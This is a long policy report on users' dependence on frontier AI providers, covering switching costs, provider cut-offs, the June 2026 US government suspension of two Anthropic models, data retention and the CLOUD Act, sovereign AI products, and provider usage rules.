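Competition protects customers only if they can switch providers, and critics say lock-in keeps many from doing so. The code is usually easy to change, because a program sends its requests to a web address and specifies a model, and a programmer can often change both in an afternoon. Most of the effort goes into making sure the results are still right after the switch.

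### What ties a customer to one model

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims and draft replies. Its staff write several pages of instructions and adjust them by trial and error until the model stops making certain mistakes. The same instructions may give different results with a rival's model, which might apply a rough guideline as a strict rule or add a polite sentence where the insurer's software expects only a number.

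The insurer then has to test the replacement. It might run both models on 2,000 old claims with known answers and find that each gets 60 wrong. But the replacement may fail on different claims, perhaps the ones with the largest payouts. Staff would have to study the new errors and rebuild the checks that used to catch the old ones.

Customized models are harder to replace than standard ones. Some providers let a customer train a closed model further on examples the customer supplies, but keep the resulting weights on their own servers. A customer who leaves can train another model on the same examples, but must pay for the training and testing again. A customer who adapts an open-weight model keeps the adapted weights.

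Employees also learn which requests work with a model and which of its answers to double-check. If changing models takes each person two hours of relearning, a company with 5,000 employees loses 10,000 hours, or about six years of one person's work.

Cloud contracts also tie customers to a provider financially. Large customers often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud company in return for a discount. If a customer still has $2 million of that commitment left to spend, a model sold through that cloud may cost it nothing extra, while a model sold elsewhere requires additional spending. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched clouds each year.

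The provider decides when to retire a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no such warning in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

When the provider retires a model, the insurer has to repeat its tests even if it stays, so this is a good time to leave. If testing the provider's next model costs £40,000 and moving to a rival costs £60,000, leaving costs only £20,000 more than staying.

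### How often customers switch

Few companies seem to change provider for work they have already set up. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 market update, 11 per cent of the teams surveyed had switched providers within a year. Another 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 per cent had changed nothing. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and benefits if people believe that customers stay, but the survey is one of the few direct measurements of switching.

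This is hard to reconcile with the large swings in market share over the same period, when OpenAI lost nearly half its share of American companies' spending. Growth may explain both. If a company spends $100,000 a year on OpenAI's models and then starts $200,000 of new work on Anthropic's, OpenAI's share falls from 100 per cent to 33 per cent even though no existing work has moved. Providers can therefore compete hard for new work even when customers leave their existing work in place.

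The survey for Andreessen Horowitz found that 81 per cent of large companies use or test at least three families of models, but a company has a backup only if someone has tested another model on the same work. A company might use one provider's model for programming, another's for customer letters and a third's for searching documents. If the first provider cuts it off, the programmers still lose their tool. The company has some advantages over one with a single supplier, since its lawyers have already approved the other two contracts and some of its staff know the models.

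### When a company ends access

On 3 June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding-tool maker Windsurf, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf was one of Anthropic's larger customers, and Mohan said it had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

At the time, OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners. Windsurf bought some capacity from other suppliers, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. The sale to OpenAI then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and in July another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company.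 Claude then became available in Windsurf again.

Anthropic's stated reasons were ordinary business ones, since few companies want to supply a rival. But Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. A company that builds on a model can find that its supplier is also a competitor and can stop selling to it because of a rumour.

In September 2025 Anthropic, which already barred users in China and some other countries, extended the ban to any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Chinese companies' majority-owned subsidiaries in Singapore, for example, also lost access. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help Chinese military projects or to build competing models through distillation. An Anthropic executive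 told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That suggests Anthropic took the security argument seriously, although keeping rivals from copying Claude also served its commercial interests.

### The suspension of June 2026

The best-documented cut-off began with an order from the US government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

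According to Anthropic, a Commerce Department letter it received on Friday 12 June ordered it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't establish a customer's nationality, and one business account may send requests for hundreds of employees. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

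The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 companies and federal agencies among them. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds waited a little longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

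Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new filter with the government's help, and acknowledged that the filter blocked harmless requests more often in routine programming. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding more restricted and basic biology questions blocked.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for government research. It described some of this as a continuation of earlier cooperation, but the government had more say over future releases after the 18-day suspension than before it.

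### What each side said

Anthropic and the government agreed that someone had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how much it mattered. The government's case comes largely from David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort.

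Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. After reviewing a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed had prompted the order, it argued that the results were minor and that other public models could produce them. It also argued that recalling models for flaws of this size would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but said that this should happen through a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

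Anthropic later ran tests and found that several weaker models, some its own and some competitors', could do everything described in the report that had prompted the order. Anthropic also said that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and is the source for the testers' opinion. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to drop the restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. They said the ban made it harder to find and fix software flaws.

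The June order may have been partly political. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit its newest models as well, so hostility to Anthropic is unlikely to fully explain the order.

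The bypass report came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. The Next Web reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with senior officials. Amazon also sold the model and stood to lose from a ban, so this is weak evidence of sabotage. But a supplier still helped trigger the loss of Anthropic's best product, and Anthropic could hardly respond by leaving Amazon.

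### Whether using a model is an export

The government has not published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it was probably the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical information as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

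Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** They fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a user of Fable 5 never receives them. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might then be an export, but most answers contain nothing of the kind.
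- **Any use of the model.** This is the reading that matches Anthropic's description of the order, and the hardest to defend. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the existing law clearly covered it.

To justify stopping all foreign use because some answers might be dangerous, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed on this. Lifting the order ended the dispute without answering the legal question. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should decide whether frontier models need licences and, if so, set standards and a procedure. Without them, a provider does not know what would lead to another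 suspension and cannot tell its customers.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's users faced a milder form of the same control. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models only to about twenty government-approved partners. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, a newsletter on Britain's reliance on foreign technology, reports that the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices made the requests because they were concerned about the models' abilities in cyberattacks and about leaks to adversaries. After more government testing, the Commerce Department cleared a general release on 8 July, and OpenAI released the models to the public the next day. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

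An executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June described a similar arrangement. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before releasing them to other partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were covered. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement.

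Anthropic's suspension rested on export controls, and the framework was not due until August, so Information Matters goes too far in treating this order as the mechanism behind both episodes. But the framework is less voluntary when the government has just shown what it can do to a company that declines a request. No law required approval of Fable 5, yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

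The two cases affected customers quite differently. A delayed release doesn't break customers' products, because nobody has built anything on the model yet. It mainly harms competition by giving approved partners a head start, which lasted 13 days for GPT-5.6.

### Britain looks for a guarantee

The British government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore British access to Fable 5. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. British users regained access at the same time as everyone else.

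On 7 July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee used the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI to argue that Britain could not count on its allies for technology. Its report, *Science diplomacy* (2026), criticised the government for having no coherent strategy for scientific partnerships. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said that Britain needed a realistic plan for critical technologies or risked having its access "cut off at the whim of its partners", as Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports. Two days later she told the Commons that the June order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The inquiry began more than a year before the suspension and took health, quantum technology and space as its examples,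 so it is better evidence of political alarm than of what British users lost.

The British government has preferred influence to self-sufficiency. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was better placed to build leverage over parts of the AI supply chain than to build all of it at home. He warned that giving up frontier AI for the sake of independence could weaken defence. Singapore's government described its need more narrowly. Asked whether the country needed continued access to frontier models, its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), called them "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research.

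How much Britain would lose without access is still unclear. In August the Cabinet Office told the business department to urgently assess the economic and security effects, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026). The department was expected to finish within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published a figure by early December.

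Any such figure would depend heavily on what people are assumed to use instead. Suppose a firm gains £10,000 a day from a frontier model and would gain £9,000 a day from the next best one. An 18-day suspension costs it £18,000 if it can switch at once and £180,000 if it has to do without AI. An estimate that ignored substitutes would be ten times too high if the firm could switch at once, but one that assumed instant switching would leave out the cost of testing the replacement.

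Ministers already cite the risk of losing access when they argue about other policies. *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British law to slow AI development would cut the country off from frontier models. The argument is plausible if providers would rather leave a medium-sized market than follow its rules. Dependence can therefore influence a government's decisions even when no provider withdraws access.

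### How much damage the suspension did

Some accounts overstate what users lost in June. The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and found their tools disabled, but the model had been public for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to test and approve much. Information Matters wrote that a British hospital, law firm or bank relying on Claude "lost the service", although every older Claude model kept working.

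The customers most at risk were probably those whose software automatically used Anthropic's newest model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their internal tools, sales systems and automated agents for hidden connections to the two models. It added that companies might need to review test procedures, promises to customers and industry rules even if they stayed with Anthropic and switched to Opus 4.8.

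The order is evidence that concentration makes it easier for a government to control access to models. When a few companies in one country run the leading models, officials can affect access for users all over the world by writing a few letters. They could not do that with hundreds of providers in dozens of countries. Because the order came from a state, it is little evidence of whether companies abuse their power over customers.

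The United States also has reasons not to suspend access often. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, compares frontier AI to satellite navigation. The mere possibility that Washington would deny them the GPS signal helped persuade Europe, Russia and China to pay for their own systems. Repeated suspensions of AI access would probably push allies towards national AI projects too, and take customers away from American companies.

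### Whether a backup would have helped

A second American provider would have been enough to maintain access in June 2026, because the order named two models from one company and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout. Between 26 and 30 June, the newest models from both companies were not generally available, but customers could still use the previous ones.

A second provider in the same country protects a customer less against a government order covering both providers than against a decision by one company. Suppose each American provider has a 5 per cent chance of cutting off a customer in a given month for its own reasons, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a government order covering all of them. The customer's chance of losing all access that month is about 7 per cent with one provider, 2.2 per cent with two and 2.0 per cent with three. The real chances are unknown, and probably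 lower, but the pattern would be the same. The second provider removes most of the risk from individual companies, and the third adds almost no protection because the order would stop all three.

An open-weight model protects against such an order if the customer has already downloaded it and has somewhere to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Eight chips with 140 gigabytes each would leave little room for users' requests, so an organisation might buy 16. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $480,000, before servers and electricity. A ministry or a large bank could afford this, but a small business would have to rent the machines. If it rented them from an American cloud company, an American order could cut off its access to them too.

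Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7* cites an editorial in The Economist, which argues that no country can realistically build its own frontier AI, so countries should build data centres and keep "a credible ability to switch to open-weight models". Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models help only up to a point. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of Chinese open models. If it asked its allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of AI and their fallback. Such a ban could not delete copies already downloaded, but a hospital or a bank would probably obey it.

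| What ends access | Second American provider | Chinese open-weight model on an American cloud | Chinese open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider drops a customer, retires a model or goes bankrupt | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A US order covers one company's models | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| A US order covers foreign use of all American frontier models | Does not help | Helps, unless the order also covers cloud services | Helps |
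| The user's own government bans Chinese models | Helps | Does not help | Does not help, if the user obeys |

Woodward and Rogoyski mainly recommend running frontier models locally. To do this with a closed American model, its owner would have to send the weights to Britain, and export law applies most clearly to transfers of this kind. The US government could refuse permission, but it would find it much harder to switch off a copy already running in Britain. They also recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. A written guarantee should carry more weight than a weekend of phone calls, but a government that cites national security may still break it.

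These backups are of little use unless the customer starts preparing before losing access. If the insurer needs four weeks to test and approve another model, an 18-day suspension ends ten days before the replacement is ready. The insurer can shorten the wait by keeping its instructions, training examples and test claims on its own machines, and by running the tests on a second model every few months.

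## Who controls the data that users hand over

A customer that leaves a provider can take its instructions and test cases, but it can't take back the documents it has already sent. Copies may stay on the provider's servers for days or years after the customer leaves. Who can read them depends on the contract, how the provider stores them, and which governments have power over the provider.

### The path of one document

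When a lawyer pastes a draft merger agreement into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the browser encrypts the text so that anyone who intercepts it on the way cannot read it. The provider's server then decrypts it, because the model has to process the actual words. The model produces the summary within seconds, and the provider no longer needs the agreement for that task.

When a lawyer gives a chatbot a merger agreement, the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps a copy. It saves the chat so that the lawyer can reopen it later, and it makes backups in case a disk fails. It may also log requests to trace faults and catch people who misuse the model. An automatic filter checks for signs of abuse, and an employee or contractor may read a conversation that the filter flags. If the chatbot searches the web for one of the merging companies, the search service also receives that company's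 name.

If a lawyer shares a contract with a chatbot, the provider may later use the conversation for training, and such records can give it an advantage over newcomers. The lawyer can delete the chat from the history, but this does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. A stranger could rarely recover anything from one contract among trillions of tokens, although models sometimes reproduce passages that appeared many times in their training data. The stored copy of the chat is the bigger risk because anyone who opens it can read the whole contract.

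The retention period determines how many copies of users' documents a provider holds. If a firm sends 200 documents a day and the provider deletes each after 30 days, the provider holds 6,000 at any time. If it keeps each for five years, the number rises to 365,000.

### What the terms allow

Providers treat businesses much better than private users. The table lists the main rules that three providers had published on their websites in late 2025.

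| Provider | Consumer chatbot | Business services |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user switches this off; normally erases deleted chats within 30 days | Does not train on customers' data by default; normally erases API records within 30 days |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user allows it, and may then keep them for up to five years; otherwise erases deleted chats within 30 days | Does not train on customers' data by default; normally erases API records within 30 days |
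| Google | May train on chats while the user's activity setting is on; keeps them for 18 months by default, and those that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | Does not train general models on customers' data without permission; retention varies by product |

The terms that govern a user's data therefore depend more on the type of account than on the brand. If a lawyer pastes an agreement into a personal account, the consumer terms apply, even if the firm has negotiated business terms for its own account. Google warned users of its consumer chatbot not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

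Some business customers can also get "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store requests after answering them. For other customers, the short retention periods have exceptions. Anthropic's terms let it keep conversations for up to two years if they broke its usage rules, and all three companies keep data longer if the law requires it.

Providers can also change the rules. Until August 2025 Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats. It then asked existing users whether it could, with the consent switch already on. Marciniak lists data retention among the matters that providers set in their terms of service and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. A private user can only accept the terms or leave, whereas a large bank can negotiate them.

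### Outsiders who want the conversations

A court can prevent a provider from keeping its promise to delete users' data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted evidence that people used the chatbot to get round paywalls, and argued that those people were especially likely to delete their chats.

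The order covered free accounts, personal subscriptions, small-team subscriptions and most API customers. It did not cover large organisations on OpenAI's Enterprise plan, universities on its education plan or API customers with zero data retention. As a result, hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the lawsuit could not get OpenAI to delete their data. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and said it kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

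OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after 26 September 2025, except those from certain accounts linked to the publishers, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations, after removing details that identified users. OpenAI replied that more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. District judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

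Removing names protects some users better than others. A request for a pasta recipe reveals nothing once the name is gone, but someone who describes a dispute at the only veterinary practice in a small town may still be easy to recognise. The court limited who could see the chats and what they could use them for, so the disclosure fell far short of publication. Still, the original order affected all users except those whose provider had stored nothing or who had bought a plan that most people can't get.

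When a company goes bankrupt, its users' chats can pass to a new owner. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. Google rehired its two founders in 2024, and the company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Many users had treated the characters as friends or partners, so the chats were unusually intimate. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported the states' objection.

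In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that user data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. American bankruptcy law restricts a sale of personal data that would break the company's own privacy policy, but many policies reserve the right to transfer data when the business changes hands. Adults who entrusted their data to Character.AI's founders in 2023 may soon have it held by a company that was not named in the policy they accepted.

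### Location, access and jurisdiction

"Data sovereignty" can mean that data stays in the country, that the provider cannot read it, or that no foreign state can demand it. A product can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a French hospital that stores patient records in Paris with an American company keeps them in the country. But the company can still read the records if it holds the encryption keys, and because it is American, a US court can order it to hand them over.

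The order would rest on the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Congress passed while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. The act settled the dispute against Microsoft by requiring American providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate, notes that this requirement covers American companies' foreign subsidiaries and can reach non-American companies with customers in the United States.

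Under the act, officials need a warrant to get the content of a file, and a judge must find probable cause to think it contains evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction. But according to Richard, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without an individual warrant, even from servers abroad. Congress was debating that law again in May 2026.

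By contrast, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, recognises a foreign court's order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. An American court could therefore order a provider to hand over data that a European regulator forbids it to release. European organisations may still lawfully store personal data with Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements for transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, partly because of American surveillance. A third is in force, and an EU court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

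### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The questions concerned data already in European data centres, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Senators asked whether Carniaux could guarantee that this data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that he could not, but that he said it had never happened. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* sums up the company's position with the quotation "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

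The testimony follows directly from the CLOUD Act, though the press treated it as a confession. Any honest witness from an American cloud company would have had to say much the same. The testimony shows what could happen but gives little indication of how often it does.

A second inquiry, in the National Assembly, pressed for numbers in May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the sworn answers. Microsoft's witness said the company had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and knew of one case involving a private company in the past three years. Amazon's witness said it had never given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google's witness said the company obeys judges in every country where it operates, and that US law lets it publish the number of FISA requests it receives only in broad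 bands, such as 0 to 500.

Disclosure under the CLOUD Act therefore seems to be rare for organisations. The evidence is weaker for secret orders. Google's witness said that the French staff knew only the published ranges, and the inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, could not see how the other companies could give exact counts of secret requests. Low numbers from calm years are also weak evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute between governments. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, pointed out that the United States had used legal tools meant for fighting terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court.

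European states also demand user data. Google receives about 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80 per cent of them. The French government is probably the one most likely to obtain an ordinary French resident's Google data. Under a regulation adopted in 2023, authorities in one EU country will also be able to order cloud providers directly to hand over electronic evidence, wherever the data are stored, a principle similar to that of the CLOUD Act. French senators object mainly to a foreign state having this power over French public data.

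### What "sovereign AI" offers

Governments that want to escape this exposure can now choose from many products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and many smaller companies sell under the name of sovereignty. It relies on public announcements, so it is a better guide to what the companies promise than to how well the products work, but it makes clear which part of the problem each product addresses.

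The simplest offer is a local data centre, sometimes with a guarantee that the provider will process the data there too. This satisfies rules about location, but the American provider still runs the machines and is still subject to American law. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an implicit admission that the data are still exposed to American law.

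**Customer-held keys** go further by letting Microsoft's customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time, leaving Microsoft with only scrambled data. This works well for an archive, but a language model needs readable text, so the customer has to unlock a document before the model can summarise it. "Confidential computing" reduces this exposure by unlocking the data only inside a sealed part of the chip, which the cloud company's staff and software are not supposed to be able to inspect. Microsoft's witness told the National Assembly that the company could not hand over data under this arrangement. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is less confident in encryption generally, because customers usually keep the keys in the cloud too.

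A local company can control a cloud service that runs on American technology. Thales, a French defence company, controls S3NS, which is built on Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat but no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini own a similar service, Bleu, built on Microsoft's technology. After five years of work, S3NS earned SecNumCloud, ANSSI's strictest qualification for cloud services. It requires protection from foreign laws, and American-owned companies cannot obtain it. Amazon chose instead to own its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries and staff it with EU residents. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that this gives narrower legal protection, because the parent company is still American.

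The large cloud companies also sell systems for defence and intelligence work that run without any connection to their global networks. These should keep working if the supplier cuts the customer off, although Meinhardt and colleagues cite doubts about how isolated some of them are.

Nationally trained models mostly serve purposes other than protecting users' data. Sarvam, an Indian company, trains models mainly on Indian data so that they understand local languages and dialects. This may improve the answers, but users' requests are private only if the servers and their operator are trustworthy. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI adapts its models to a country's language and needs but doesn't let governments inspect or change the underlying system. Some countries provide data as part of what they give in return. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Iceland's partnership with OpenAI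 on preserving its language as an example.

### Why the dependence remains

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that sovereign AI products more often change the form of a country's dependence on American suppliers than end it. Nvidia has helped set up ready-made AI data centres, which it calls "AI factories", in at least 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. A country that buys an AI factory gains control over who runs the machines, but it would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another make of chip, and it needs American permission to import the chips. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of US export controls.

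Smaller suppliers also depend on American companies for chips and models. Sovereign Australia AI, which plans to build a model for Australia, relies on Nvidia's chips, and most companies that localise models start from American open-weight ones. Rules about where data is stored also can't stop a company from dropping a project, as OpenAI did when it shelved its British data-centre project on its own initiative.

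Stanford HAI, which published the study, has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors is a consultant to Google. The main finding is awkward for those companies, which makes it more credible. The advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers deserves more caution, because it suits those suppliers. The brief also recommends open-weight models, which suits most of those suppliers less well.

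France's Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical research data, shows how a temporary dependence can last. According to the Sénat's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails*, a summary of the 2025 inquiry, the government chose Microsoft's cloud in 2019 because it was available immediately. A French alternative appeared to meet the security requirements but cost more and would have taken five to eight months longer. Microsoft was supposed to host the platform for two years but was still hosting it after six, and the inquiry expected a move to cost far more than a protected service would have cost at the start. The platform chose Scaleway, a French provider, in 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026).

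### What each option protects and costs

| Option | Who can read the document | Who can compel disclosure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider, business terms | The provider, while it keeps a copy | The United States and other states where the provider operates | The subscription |
| The same provider with European servers | The provider, while it keeps a copy | The United States and European states | Possibly fewer services to choose from |
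| Customer-held keys and confidential computing | In principle, only the customer | The same states, but the provider has little readable to give them | Guarding the keys; a customer who loses them loses the data |
| European operator using American software | The operator | European states, and the United States only if it has some hold on the operator | 25–40 per cent more for a SecNumCloud service |
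| Open-weight model on the customer's own machines | The customer's own staff | The customer's own state | Hardware, engineers and usually a weaker model |

The figure for the SecNumCloud surcharge comes from France's national auditors, whom Richard cites, and compares qualified and unqualified services from the same provider. A town that spends €100,000 a year on its cloud would pay €25,000 to €40,000 more. That is reasonable for child-protection files but hard to justify for swimming pool opening hours. Richard's committee applied similar reasoning to a bill that would have required protected hosting for all public data. It limited the duty to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and delayed it until 2030. The French competition authority had also warned that a general duty could backfire because young European companies might be unable to afford the qualification.

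Running an open-weight model locally gives the strongest protection from outsiders, because no provider receives the document and so none can train on it, sell it or surrender it. This can cost less than replacing a frontier model. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 32 gigabytes and fits on a single professional graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The lawyer could use such a model to summarise contracts in the office, though its judgement about an unusual clause may not be reliable.

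The firm must then protect the machine itself. Amazon's witness argued that large clouds protect data better than most organisations can on their own. Amazon has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right about a small law office with no security staff, where a criminal break-in is more likely than an American warrant. Such a firm's data may be safer in a business account with zero data retention than on a neglected server in its own office.

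Keeping data within a country can also be dangerous. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Amazon helped Ukraine move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government authorities out of reach of missile strikes. A strict rule that public data must stay in the country would have forbidden the transfer.

A localisation rule also makes it easier for a government to reach its own citizens' data, because its police can go to the data centre. India's data protection law lets the state obtain personal data without consent for purposes such as security and public order, as Richard notes, and Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. The first large foreign partner in OpenAI's data-centre programme was the United Arab Emirates, which the campaign group Freedom House rates "not free". A hospital in Lyon may have good reason to keep its records away from American courts, but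 a journalist investigating their own government may be safer with a server abroad.

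## Who is allowed to use which models, and for what

A customer who accepts a provider's data terms still needs the provider's permission to use the model. For example, a small security firm may want to use a frontier model to search a client's software for flaws. The provider may have kept the model for its own staff or released it only to selected organisations. If the firm qualifies, it may have to prove its identity. Its work must also fit the terms of use, which may forbid some kinds of hacking even with the client's consent. If the provider mistakes the firm for a criminal and bans it, the firm needs a way to appeal.

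Most of these controls end once a firm has downloaded the weights of an open-weight model. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot see how the firm uses the model or cut off its access.

### The rules of three providers

The table gives the main rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published by late 2025, plus the vetting that Anthropic added in 2026 for its most capable hacking model.

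| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Government ID to unlock some advanced models through the API | Phone number for a consumer account; security requirements for Mythos | Google account; API users must be adults |
| Competing models | Customers may not use outputs to develop them; business terms exempt some classifiers for internal use | Business customers may not use the service to build competing products or train competing models | API customers may not use the service to develop them |
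| Outside researchers | Can apply for API credits | Can apply for free API credits for safety research | Academics can apply for API credits |
| Appeal after a ban | To OpenAI | To Anthropic | To Google |

The clauses on competing models protect providers from distillation, but they can also hinder a rival that does its own research. A developer trying to catch up may want to use the best coding assistant to help build its model, which a strict reading of the terms would forbid. Anthropic's wording is the broadest because it covers competing products as well as models. Under such wording, a provider whose model serves many lines of business could treat a large number of its customers as competitors.

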